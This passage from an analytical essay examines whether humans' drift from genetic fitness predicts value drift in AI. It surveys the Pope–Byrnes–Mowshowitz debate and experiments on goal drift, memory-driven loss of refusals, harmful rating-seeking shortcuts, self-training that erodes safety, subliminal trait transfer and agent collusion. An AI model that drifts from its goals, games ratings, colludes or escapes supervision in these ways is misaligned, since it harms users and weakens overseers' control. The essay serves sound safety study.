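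Sotala objects, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, that people limited their families long before modern contraception, often by killing newborns or leaving them to die. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers, for whom children are a burden on the move, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. Sotala concludes that humans evolved to weigh children against other things they want, and still do. He adds, following a suggestion by Hanson, that wealth may be returning us to the habits of foragers.

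This is good evidence that choosing to have fewer children is not new, but it doesn't show that the old choices lowered fitness. A mother who must walk all day and can carry only one child may lose both if she tries to keep two, so an infanticide may leave her with more surviving children. Limiting births doesn't seem to have had this effect in Uppsala. But human numbers grew very slowly for most of prehistory, so the average woman then must have had only a little over two children who survived to have their own. Couples with two children today are not far below that. The biggest change is in how many children they could raise if they tried.

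One reader objected that the drives people have always had now lead to fewer and fewer children, and that this is enough for the comparison with AI to hold. Sotala largely agreed. He accepts that a drive can keep operating after its effect on fitness has changed, and rejects only the stronger claim that human behaviour has become unrecognisable compared with what selection favoured. He cites a survey in which 78% of people had children or wanted them, and he thinks birth rates have been falling for too short a time to show where they will end up. The selection estimates support his caution about the long run, but they give no reason to expect the fall to reverse soon.

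Soares sets birth rates aside and asks what people would choose if they thought it over. He expects most would refuse to trade their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a better calculation of where to live, just as they would refuse to give up the pleasure of eating. He also imagines children who move their minds into computers and leave their DNA behind, and expects their parents would go on loving them. He argues that people who care about their children are still not trying to spread their genes.

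He is probably right, but his claim is about aims, so birth rates can't confirm or refute it. Even the Hutterites, who had one of the highest fertility rates on record, might have refused the swap.

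## Whether AI training has the same two processes

AI systems could drift from their target for the same reason as humans only if their development also combines a slow correcting process with a much faster one. Pope argued in 2023 that it doesn't, and several writers have disputed his reasons. Much of the dispute is about how human abilities rose so fast, but the more important question for value drift is how closely people will supervise AI systems that keep learning.

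### Learning that died with the learner

Pope starts with an animal species that has no culture. Together, the animals of one generation make many billions of learning steps, but nearly everything they learned dies with them, and the next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Humans also pass on some of what they know before they die, which amounts to giving the next learners better training data. This let knowledge build up at a fraction of the speed at which brains learn, instead of at the speed of selection, and Pope bases his 100,000-fold estimate on that difference.

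On this account, the sharp rise in human abilities didn't require a sudden change in the brain. Brains had been improving smoothly, but the improvements made little lasting difference until culture let people pass on what they had learned, which had previously been lost at death.

AI developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep what it learns. They don't start millions of small learners, let each take a billion steps, delete them all and then adjust the design slightly. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 took as much computing power as the final training run. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another. One such method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the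 inner process as in the outer one. Later work got about the same performance with almost no inner process.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but the waste is comparatively small because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest (a tenth, plus a hundredth, and so on), so reusing all of it perfectly would be a modest gain. Even if computing only doubled each time, perfect reuse could at most double the total, which is far less than a factor of a billion.

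This is a good reason not to expect AI abilities to jump for the reason human abilities did, but it has less bearing on aims. In the conversion model of small families, an aim that lowered fitness took over a population with only one round of copying per generation, so values can drift without a sudden rise in ability.

### Three conditions for a repeat

To repeat the human case for the same reasons, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

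1. Deliberately build a learner inside the training process, with a measure of success that includes nothing about human values.
2. Give that learner billions of times as much optimisation power as the training process around it.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention.

In humans, the inner learner is the brain. Its success is measured by its reward circuits and its errors in predicting what it will sense, neither of which involves genetic fitness. Natural selection does not act during a person's lifetime to stop them from learning a habit that will leave them childless. A developer worried that they have accidentally built such a learner could look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times as often as the training process.

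Pope compares evolution to a car company owned by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because the owners used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers also have to stop their cars from catching fire, but they would learn nothing useful about fuel tanks from those explosions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that the conditions are too strict, because a learner that escapes control is dangerous whether or not anyone meant to build it. It also needs only enough power that the training process can't keep it in check, not billions of times as much as that process has. He added that selection always limited culture, and did so better when culture changed slowly. Religious movements that encouraged celibacy, for example, stayed small because they produced few children.

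The moving-optimum model supports Mowshowitz on the ratio of speeds, because it shows that a correcting process can fall badly behind without being a billion times slower. In the worked example, the population's fitness fell by nearly half when the optimum moved only a tenth of a standard deviation per generation.

Pope replied that the list covers only a repeat of the human case by the same mechanism, not every way an AI could go wrong. That makes the list easier to defend but less reassuring, because a project that meets none of the three conditions could still produce a system whose aims drift for some other reason.

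### Is the human case evidence about AI?

The two also disagree about whether human history tells us anything about AI. Call the human outcome E, meaning the sudden rise in abilities together with the break from fitness. Call G the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to produce such outcomes. How far E supports G depends on this ratio:

P(E given G) / P(E given not-G)

Soares's argument from the human example works only if the ratio is large. Pope thinks it is close to one, because selection wasted what animals learned, making E almost certain whether or not G is true.

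Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, we would find that reassuring about AI. He concludes that what actually happened must be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replies that the world Mowshowitz imagines is close to impossible.

An example with numbers shows how both could have a point. Suppose G starts with a 50% chance of being true, and E is certain if G is true. If E had a 95% chance even without G, observing E raises the probability of G only to 51%. If E had a 10% chance without G, the probability rises to 91%. In both cases, the imagined history would have ruled G out. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence, but it could be very weak. Its strength depends on how likely the human outcome was without G, and we can't judge that without knowing what culture changed.

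### What did culture change?

Researchers disagree on the answer. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a 2025 essay, cites Jan Kulveit's point that the crucial innovation might have been symbolic language, accurate imitation or new social structures. Kulveit, who wrote one of the main replies to Pope, also disputes that other animals lost nearly everything they learned. Many animals teach their young, leave chemical signals or change the surroundings their offspring grow up in, as beavers do with dams. In two areas of a monkey's brain, about a tenth of the cells respond the same way when the monkey does something and when it watches another do it, so monkeys seem to have plenty of brainpower for imitation. If passing on lessons was so valuable and animals could do it, it is strange that only humans took off.

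Kulveit suggests that culture may have worked more like new software than a wider channel. Modems let old telephone lines carry far more information without new wires, and that kind of upgrade can arrive suddenly.

Pope's answer was that the animals' channels were already full. Suppose genes add g units of useful information per generation, and a full channel holds a fixed amount K. After n generations, the species has:

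gn + K

A culture that keeps growing adds a further c units every generation, which gives:

(g + c)n

With g = 1, K = 100 and c = 1,000, the animal species has 200 units after 100 generations and the human one has about 100,000. The animals have a fixed head start, while humans progress faster than animals in every generation. Kulveit doubted that the channels were full. He thought animals could have passed on more but would have gained too little for it to be worthwhile.

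If Kulveit is right, we can't rule out a sudden jump from some new way for AI systems to share what they learn, although his objection isn't evidence that one is coming. Whether he is right matters less for value drift, because both men accept that human culture accumulates from one generation to the next. That accumulation is enough for people's aims to move away from fitness, whatever made it possible.

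### Weights and genomes

Selection and gradient descent also differ in what they can change. Selection changes only how common genetic variants are, and what an organism learns affects this only by changing how many descendants it leaves. Gradient descent directly adjusts the individual weights of the learned network.

Suppose a girl learns that a certain berry makes people ill. The lesson changes the connections between her brain cells, but not her genes. If it saves her life and she has children, her genes become slightly more common, but her children still have to learn about the berry for themselves or from someone else. In contrast, if a model gives the wrong answer about the berry in training, gradient descent changes the weights that produced the answer, and the model keeps the correction.

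Byrnes makes a similar comparison with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code that researchers write to build and train the program, a lifetime of learning to the training, and an adult to the trained program. Evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few of the code's settings, if the researchers run one. So a model's weights correspond to what a brain has learned, not to its genes.

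This difference gives developers a far more precise tool than selection. If a woman wants only one child, selection can only make the genes that inclined her that way rarer in later generations. A developer who finds an unwanted aim in a model can train against it in that same model.

But gradient descent responds only to errors that developers measure. If a stand-in goal leads a model to the same answers as the intended goal on every training example, the error is the same for both, so the gradient doesn't favour the intended one. Natural selection has a similar problem when a population has no genetic variation for a trait. Being able to edit the weights directly therefore weakens the argument from speed much more than it weakens the claim about stand-in goals.

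Training also doesn't change everything an AI system depends on. Notes the system has saved and code it has written are stored outside the network, just as a recipe book is outside the cook's genes. Developers have to find these notes and code before they can delete or rewrite them.

### Are modern people a fresh training run?

Pope argues that a forager long ago and an office worker today are two separate training runs on different data, because people learn throughout their lives. He therefore rejects a comparison often made by people who use the human example, which treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. That comparison would require the same human to be trained in one world and then released into the other.

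He is largely right about learned values. A child born in São Paulo forms her values from the people and things around her, rather than starting out with a forager's values and then losing them. If she grows up wanting a career and one child, this shows that similar brains learn different aims in different surroundings, just as networks of the same kind learn different things from different data. A villager who moves to a city at 40 would be closer to a trained system in deployment, though she too would keep learning.

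Pope's claim doesn't work for inherited drives. The office worker inherited his taste for sugar, and selection has had too few generations since industrialisation to change it much. Each child today learns about the modern world afresh, but with inherited rewards. The argument from speed is mainly about those rewards, so Pope's claim doesn't refute it.

AI developers could create the same problem if they built an automatic scorer from people's ratings of short answers, then used it to train a system that works alone for days. Even if they trained the system in a fresh run, the scorer would be scoring behaviour unlike anything the raters saw, much as a sweet tooth that evolved when sugar was scarce now influences what people choose in a supermarket. The developers could fix this much faster than natural selection could, because they can replace the scorer before the next training run.

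Mowshowitz finds the idea of fresh training runs worrying for another reason. If a system's aims depend entirely on how it learns and what data it gets, they may change whenever developers change either one, which happens all the time. Pope replied that a system's aims couldn't come from anywhere else, since developers influence a model through these choices. That is a fair answer as long as developers choose the data, but it is less reassuring when AI systems do.

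### AIs that refine their own training data

Pope thinks AI could still progress very quickly if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out training data that gave them new abilities. For example, a system might run a rapid cycle of biological experiments and learn from the results. He expects smaller jumps in ability than culture produced in humans, with chances to test for problems along the way. He also expects a system to need data from a new field before it becomes good at that field.

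He considers the data route riskier, because it could create strange feedback loops that lead a system away from values compatible with ours. Models get their values much more from their data than from their design. Switching to a different version of gradient descent would probably have little effect on how nice a language model is, but changing its training text could have a large effect. The direct effect of training is fairly predictable, since a model trained to do something in one situation becomes more likely to do similar things in similar situations. The long-term effects of training each model on the outputs of earlier ones are harder to foresee. Developers had already begun to do this by 2023, for instance with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model rewrites texts and then trains on the new versions.

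In a typical training loop, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and developers train the next model on the best ones. The judge might be a person, a test or another model. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Pope says this kind of learning requires a system to be better at recognising good outputs than at producing them.

The loop can drift if the judge is biased. Suppose its scores reflect both an answer's quality and how confident it sounds, and that answers vary equally and independently in the two. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then raises confidence as much as quality. Once the answers are about as good as they can get, nearly all further gains in score come from confidence. Confidence then plays the same role as sweetness when food is plentiful. Chess programs avoid this problem because the rules determine who won, but few real-world activities have such a reliable judge.

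Byrnes doubts that a need for new data would slow an AI down as much as Pope expects. Some researchers make far more progress than others from the same number of measurements, and sometimes the answer is already in published papers that nobody has analysed properly. Mathematicians get better at judging ideas without any outside check. If AI systems develop the same skill, supervisors will learn little from counting experiments about how much the systems' thinking has changed.

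Pope expects existing safety methods to keep working when AIs lead the research. He lists eight methods for aligning models and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. Some would need ordinary engineering work. For example, the settings for training on human feedback might need adjusting for a new design that looks up text in a database. His main exception is methods that depend on a model's internal structure.

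This is a forecast, and he urges researchers to test the combinations. The list is also limited evidence about AI-led research, because people made all eleven advances and other people had time to adapt to them. AIs doing research might make changes much faster. Mowshowitz objects that methods which work at today's level of ability may fail at a much higher one. Pope answers that he is claiming only that AI-led research wouldn't cause misalignment by itself.

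### A designer who doesn't come back

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In his story, Ev designs people's drives and then leaves for 100,000 years. Ev stands for the programmers, and a human lifetime of learning stands for AI training. In this analogy, the brain's billion updates are ordinary training, so the huge ratio between the brain's updates and selection's no longer matters. The trouble starts because people keep changing their own world while Ev isn't there to watch. Byrnes doesn't think this was a one-off result of inventing culture. He expects that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised when she returned.

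Pope had already objected to versions of the analogy that put programmers in evolution's place, because programmers choose their training methods for very different reasons. He is right about that, but Ev has a programmer's reasons, and her problem is that she isn't there to supervise. Real developers can stay and supervise, so the story doesn't show how likely they are to make the same mistake.

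Byrnes considers three ways they might do better than Ev, and is sceptical of each:

- **People could take part in every step.** They could then say what they want whenever the system discovers something new. But this limits how much the AI can help. An AI that needs people at every step might make researchers 50% more productive, but Byrnes doesn't think it could make them ten times as productive, so he expects developers to build systems that work without them.
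- **The AI could keep its good motives as it learns.** Byrnes worries that a system able to find creative solutions to technical problems might also find creative ways to satisfy its own drives.
- **Developers could give the AI explicit goals.** Ev couldn't do this for fitness. But we have no historical example of how such goals hold up when a system repeatedly changes how it understands the world.

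He supports testing before release but doesn't think it can give much certainty. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and still can't predict what humanity will be like.

More optimistic writers, among whom Byrnes counts Pope and Beren Millidge, think an AI's grasp of what people want could extend further than its abilities, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. For example, most people don't know how to make a super-plague, but they know they don't want one. A reader of Byrnes's essay added that developers can give a model far more detail about human wishes than Ev gave people about fitness, including court judgments, philosophy books and written rules. Byrnes replied that nobody had yet tested how well this would work, because the models of the time couldn't keep building on their own discoveries without people. He made that judgement in early 2025,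 and it may now be out of date.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes Ev's absence as "optimization slack", the room a learner has before the outer process corrects it. Natural selection leaves enormous slack because it gets only one noisy result per lifetime. Training with human feedback on every output leaves little. A system that can change its own learning process and choose its own data could have a lot. The essay proposes training two agents, one with frequent feedback and one with rare feedback, then comparing how well they stay aligned in an unfamiliar situation.

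Drift doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of steps between corrections. If each step changes a system's aims slightly in a random direction, going from 100 uncorrected steps to 10,000 makes the typical deviation only ten times as large, because many of the changes cancel out. If every step changes the aims in the same direction, as it would with a biased judge, the deviation becomes 100 times as large. Developers would therefore need to know what is influencing a system's aims as well as how long it runs without correction.

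One reader of the essay thought that measuring slack wouldn't settle the debate. Finding a lot of it in AI training would change minds on Pope's side, but finding little wouldn't reassure people on Yudkowsky's side, because they doubt that people can and will supervise AI well enough.

### Long chains of reasoning

Many models now write out a long series of steps before they answer. Another reader asked whether this recreates Pope's three conditions, since the model does a lot of work on a hard problem before training updates it.

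AI training has some resemblance to the two human processes. Suppose developers have a model produce 1,000 chains of reasoning, each 100,000 word fragments long, before they change its weights once. The model then takes 100 million small steps per update, about a tenth of the learning steps Pope estimates for one human generation. The model can't draw on earlier chains when it produces a new one. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new chat, where the model no longer has the explanation. Each conversation is a bit like the life of an animal without culture, whose learning is lost when it dies.

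Another commenter pointed out two important differences. First, training can use the contents of a chain, while natural selection can't encode what an animal saw in its offspring's genes. In a common form of training, gradient descent makes the steps of a successful chain more likely in future. Second, the model begins each new chain with the same weights, which already contain a lot of information about what people value.

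These differences are good reasons to think that long reasoning alone doesn't recreate the human situation. But the first difference gives developers less control if they reward only the final answer, because a successful chain of reasoning can include bad steps, and training will strengthen those too. The commenter also expected developers to move away from reasoning in human language, which would make it harder to train on the chains' contents.

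### Pairs of processes in AI development

Reasoning that disappears at the end of a conversation can't build up as culture does, but other processes in AI development leave lasting results. The table applies the four conditions for a harmful gap to the most likely pairs of processes, with the correcting process listed first and the fast process second. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The entries are judgements based on how each process works, not measurements.

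| Pair | Changes situations or aims? | Do the results persist? | Is correction too slow? | Does anything hold it to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and reasoning in context | Yes, within one conversation | No, unless someone saves them or trains on them | Rarely matters, because the changes disappear | Yes, the weights stay the same |
| Training before release and stored memory | Yes, possibly both | Yes, until someone deletes them | Yes, if memories build up faster than developers check them | Partly: the weights stay the same, but memories affect what the model does |
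| Training and changes to tools or code | Mainly situations | Yes | Yes, if changes take effect before anyone reviews them | Partly: tests may show that code works, but not that it serves the developers' aims |
| Human-led research and AI-led research | Yes, both, through new models | Yes, in later models | More likely as people review a smaller share of the work | Depends on the aims of the AI researchers |

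Stored memory is the closest match to culture. Suppose an assistant records in its memory that a safety warning annoyed a user. After dozens of similar notes, it might stop giving warnings, even though its weights haven't changed. Developers who tested it with an empty memory wouldn't notice. If many copies of the assistant shared a memory, the habit could spread to all of them without further training. But the developers could erase the habit from every copy at once, which nobody can do with a human custom.

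Changes to tools and code are more like building a refinery, because they give a system new options that may suit a flawed aim better than the old ones did. For instance, a system rewarded for passing tests might do more harm once it can edit the tests.

AI-led research comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but human history is a poor guide to it. Pope notes that people have never been able to redesign their own brains, so culture didn't involve this kind of feedback loop. Byrnes says that the human equivalent would be early people breeding more intelligent descendants, whereas people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. AI systems that help design their successors' training and safety tests could also take over part of the process that is supposed to correct them, whereas culture never gained control of how natural selection works.

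## Experiments on AI systems that keep changing after training

Researchers can't rerun human history with a slower culture, but they can run the same AI system with and without a memory, or pause its training every few steps to test it. Several groups have changed a system's context, memory, tools or weights, or let models learn from one another, and then checked whether the system still did what its developers wanted. When it doesn't, its aims may have drifted, it may have lost some of its safety training (such as the habit of refusing harmful requests), or it may have made a mistake. Papers on the subject tend to use one name for all three, though only a change in aims is value drift.

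### A longer context

A language model's context is the text it works from, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, gave each model a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each model then came under pressure from messages that conflicted with its goal, such as staff complaints about low profits, but nobody told it to change the goal. Each model also ran the fund without this pressure. A model that put 80% of its money into shares that fit its goal without pressure, but only 60% under pressure, had a drift score of 0.2.

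All four models drifted when the system prompt only stated the goal. When that goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A firmer prompt, which called profit the model's "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the models first had to pursue profit as a temporary goal, then notice when the fund had grown large enough and go back to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the temporary phase and found that longer phases led to more drift afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). In 240 runs, it always bought shares consistent with that goal, although it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

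To find out why models drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length, made of one repeated token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. They then kept the phase but replaced the model's replies with gibberish, and drift rose with the number of gibberish replies. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

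A model that answers in gibberish because its earlier answers were gibberish hasn't acquired a new aim. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o mini what its goal was at the end of the original test, its answer usually fitted the competing goal. Its aims may therefore have changed within the conversation, which would meet the first condition for a harmful gap. The second condition, persistence, wasn't met, because a new conversation would start from the original instructions.

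Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for all 30 quarters. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had the new model continue from there. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reason before answering did better, but those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal without fully acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test in which the goal changed. All the models in the pressure test inherited the same record, so a different record might have given different results. Similar experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily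 on the setting.

Some of this drift came from models misunderstanding the budget. In some runs, they put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already had. When models were told in the system prompt that existing holdings counted as part of the budget, GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly, but most other models changed little.

Menon and colleagues also tested a correction. After 15 quarters of pursuing profit, they changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the reasoning version of the same Claude model usually switched. This is relevant to the third condition because it shows that a prompt correction can fail when a model's own record influences it more than the prompt does. However, the researchers didn't announce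 the change, so some models may not have detected it.

### Stored memory

Memory lets a system keep what it learns after a conversation ends. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down useful strategies. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With its notes in the context, it refused 54.4%. It produced the requested code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, and in the remaining quarter it neither refused nor succeeded.

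The agent's safety training had lost some of its effect, but nothing suggests the agent had begun to want to write malware. Its weights hadn't changed, so deleting the notes should bring the refusals back. The experiment compared the notes with an empty memory and didn't test unrelated notes of the same length, so we can't tell whether the strategies themselves mattered or whether any long text about coding would have had the same effect.

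In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned an agent good ratings. One medical agent's memory showed that patients liked reassurance, and when a new patient had been shot, the agent told them to breathe deeply. Across seven models, the agents took harmful shortcuts in 71.8% of cases on average, but never without such memories. This looks more like drift in aims, since the agents behaved as though high ratings were the goal. Some of it was probably poor judgement, because a reminder that memories were "for reference only" reduced the rate to 51.4%. The same reminder raised the coding agent's refusals to 66.9%.

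The researchers had written these histories to favour the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show that normal use would produce such memories. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own memory, and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe, so the earlier tests gave no warning. Shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had apparently learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

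Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a less dramatic habit, the use of a coding tool to solve maths problems. They gave models up to five easy problems before some hard ones, and kept the earlier results in the context. Models lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 on a hard one. Two versions of Qwen3-4B had extra training to encourage tool use, by methods called DPO and GRPO.

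| Model | Tool use after no easy problems | Tool use after five | Accuracy on hard problems after no easy ones | Accuracy after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

This left the agents worse off by the experiment's own payoffs, although Han and colleagues describe it as agents giving up their training for self-interested strategies. The GRPO version saved about 0.2 points per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost about 0.7 through wrong answers. The agents made an ordinary error by carrying a habit that suited easy problems over to hard ones. The accuracy of the model without extra training barely fell, and it varied between rounds by almost as much as it dropped overall.

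### New tools and procedures

A system can also save its mistakes in the tools it writes. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but could contain a trap, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In a separate test, the researchers offered agents software projects with hidden malicious code. The most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of them, but 69% when it was instructed to check for safety.

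Neither result shows that the agents changed. Shao and colleagues didn't compare them with agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, and that code might have been just as insecure. The experiments are better evidence for the second condition, since an insecure tool can repeat the same error every time an agent uses it.

Changing a system's working procedure had a clearer effect. Shao and colleagues used a program that redesigned an agent's procedure over 20 rounds to improve its scores on coding problems. The best procedure had the model make three attempts and choose one. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the underlying model did not change.

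Choosing among three attempts could explain most of this drop. If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the final step always picks a non-refusal when there is one, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. That happens 4.8% of the time if the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, because they respond to the same request, so this is only a rough check. But it shows how a change in the system's situation alone can make safety training lose its effect. Telling the final step to pay attention to safety raised refusals only to 13.1%.

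### Further training

Changes to the weights can last longer than notes and are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues trained models with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and learns by solving them. They tested the models' safety every ten steps for 200 steps, and it declined gradually, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a different self-training system, an agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training but did neither afterwards.

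These agents seem to have lost safety training while practising something else. The change met the first two conditions, because it affected behaviour and remained in the weights. When the researchers gave one model a short round of safety training to correct it, its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A longer round might have raised it further.

Other kinds of training have very different effects on values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small models through two common stages of training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. They regularly asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive,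 neutral or opposed.

Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. One training set contained real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of the relevant ones were neutral. Training on it raised one model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. A different set, in which 67% of the relevant examples were supportive, made the same model's answers 15 points more supportive. Developers use both sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

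Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two popular datasets then changed answers little on many topics. On climate change, however, two of the three methods raised supportive answers by 20 and 27 points, more than the second set of examples had moved answers about immigration. The researchers think the effect was usually small because the better and worse answers in these datasets differ mostly in style. When they trained instead on 9,453 pairs they had made, in which the two answers took opposite sides, DPO raised supportive answers about immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised them by 15. PPO, the third method, still had almost no effect.

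PPO includes a brake. It trains the model to maximise:

average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that change. When Bhatia and colleagues lowered β, the model's values could move further. The penalty works against the fourth condition for a harmful gap because it holds the learning process to an earlier target. It does this whether or not that target was a good one, so it would also preserve a flaw the model already had.

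Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in Gemini, where most safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team cautioned that this may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini.

Bhatia and colleagues' study comes the closest of these to measuring learned values, although an opinion about immigration isn't necessarily an aim a model would act on. The study shows how further training could change a system's values, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in use, because the developers' choice of data caused the changes.

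### From one model to another

People can pick up aims from others without anyone deciding to teach them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that something similar can happen between language models, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. Then they trained another model, the student, on the numbers alone. After this training, the student was more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

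A developer who read the training data would have seen only numbers, so this kind of change could escape correction. But Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of training that freezes the original weights, W₀, and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow grids of numbers, r (the rank) is their width, and α controls the strength of the addition. For a block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, ordinary training adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

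Nief and colleagues trained student models on 10,000 lists of numbers, using low-rank adapters of different ranks. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at lower and higher ranks, and vanished when they trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins didn't pass on at all, and they found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on testing the student with the same system prompt used in training. One version of Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. With a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

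In small open models, a preference can pass between models and persist in the weights, but usually only under narrow conditions. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their own explanation applies to those models.

Developers may have trouble filtering out more serious traits too. In another research update, Google DeepMind reported that removing fine-tuning examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly. It examined three Gemini traits that it called hereditary: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

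Groups of models can also develop preferences that none of their members had. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a model at random and had each copy choose a letter from a list of ten. Both copies in a pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five meetings and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. For all four models tested, the group settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

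When the only choices were Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not statistically different from chance. By their third meeting they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they responded unevenly to failure. A copy that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. The small preference for M grew with further meetings, and groups tended to settle on M. A developer who tested only a single fresh copy would have found no preference.

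Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share of the group these agents had to make up to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that had agreed on Q switched to M without any such agents. These experiments show lasting change in a group, but not drift from a target, since neither letter was better.

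In a game that Han and colleagues designed, the change did go against training. Eight agents each chose whether to collude. Colluders gained a fifth of their capital if enough of them joined in, and lost a fifth if not. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. The researchers had trained some versions of the model not to collude. When success needed four colluders, 77% of agents without this training colluded at first, compared with 57% after DPO and 36% after GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion rose in all versions as agents saw it succeed. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, then seven, then all eight.

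When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. So the same agents, with the same ability to learn from one another, could move away from their training or back towards it, depending on what the game rewarded.

Training held up better in a bargaining game where some agents had to push a number up and others had to push it down. Over six rounds, agents using GPT-4.1-mini or the untrained Qwen3-4B increasingly failed to push in their assigned direction, but the failure rate stayed low for agents using Qwen3-4B with DPO training for their role. This weakens Han and colleagues' general conclusion that such training offers little protection.

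### Does the time between corrections matter?

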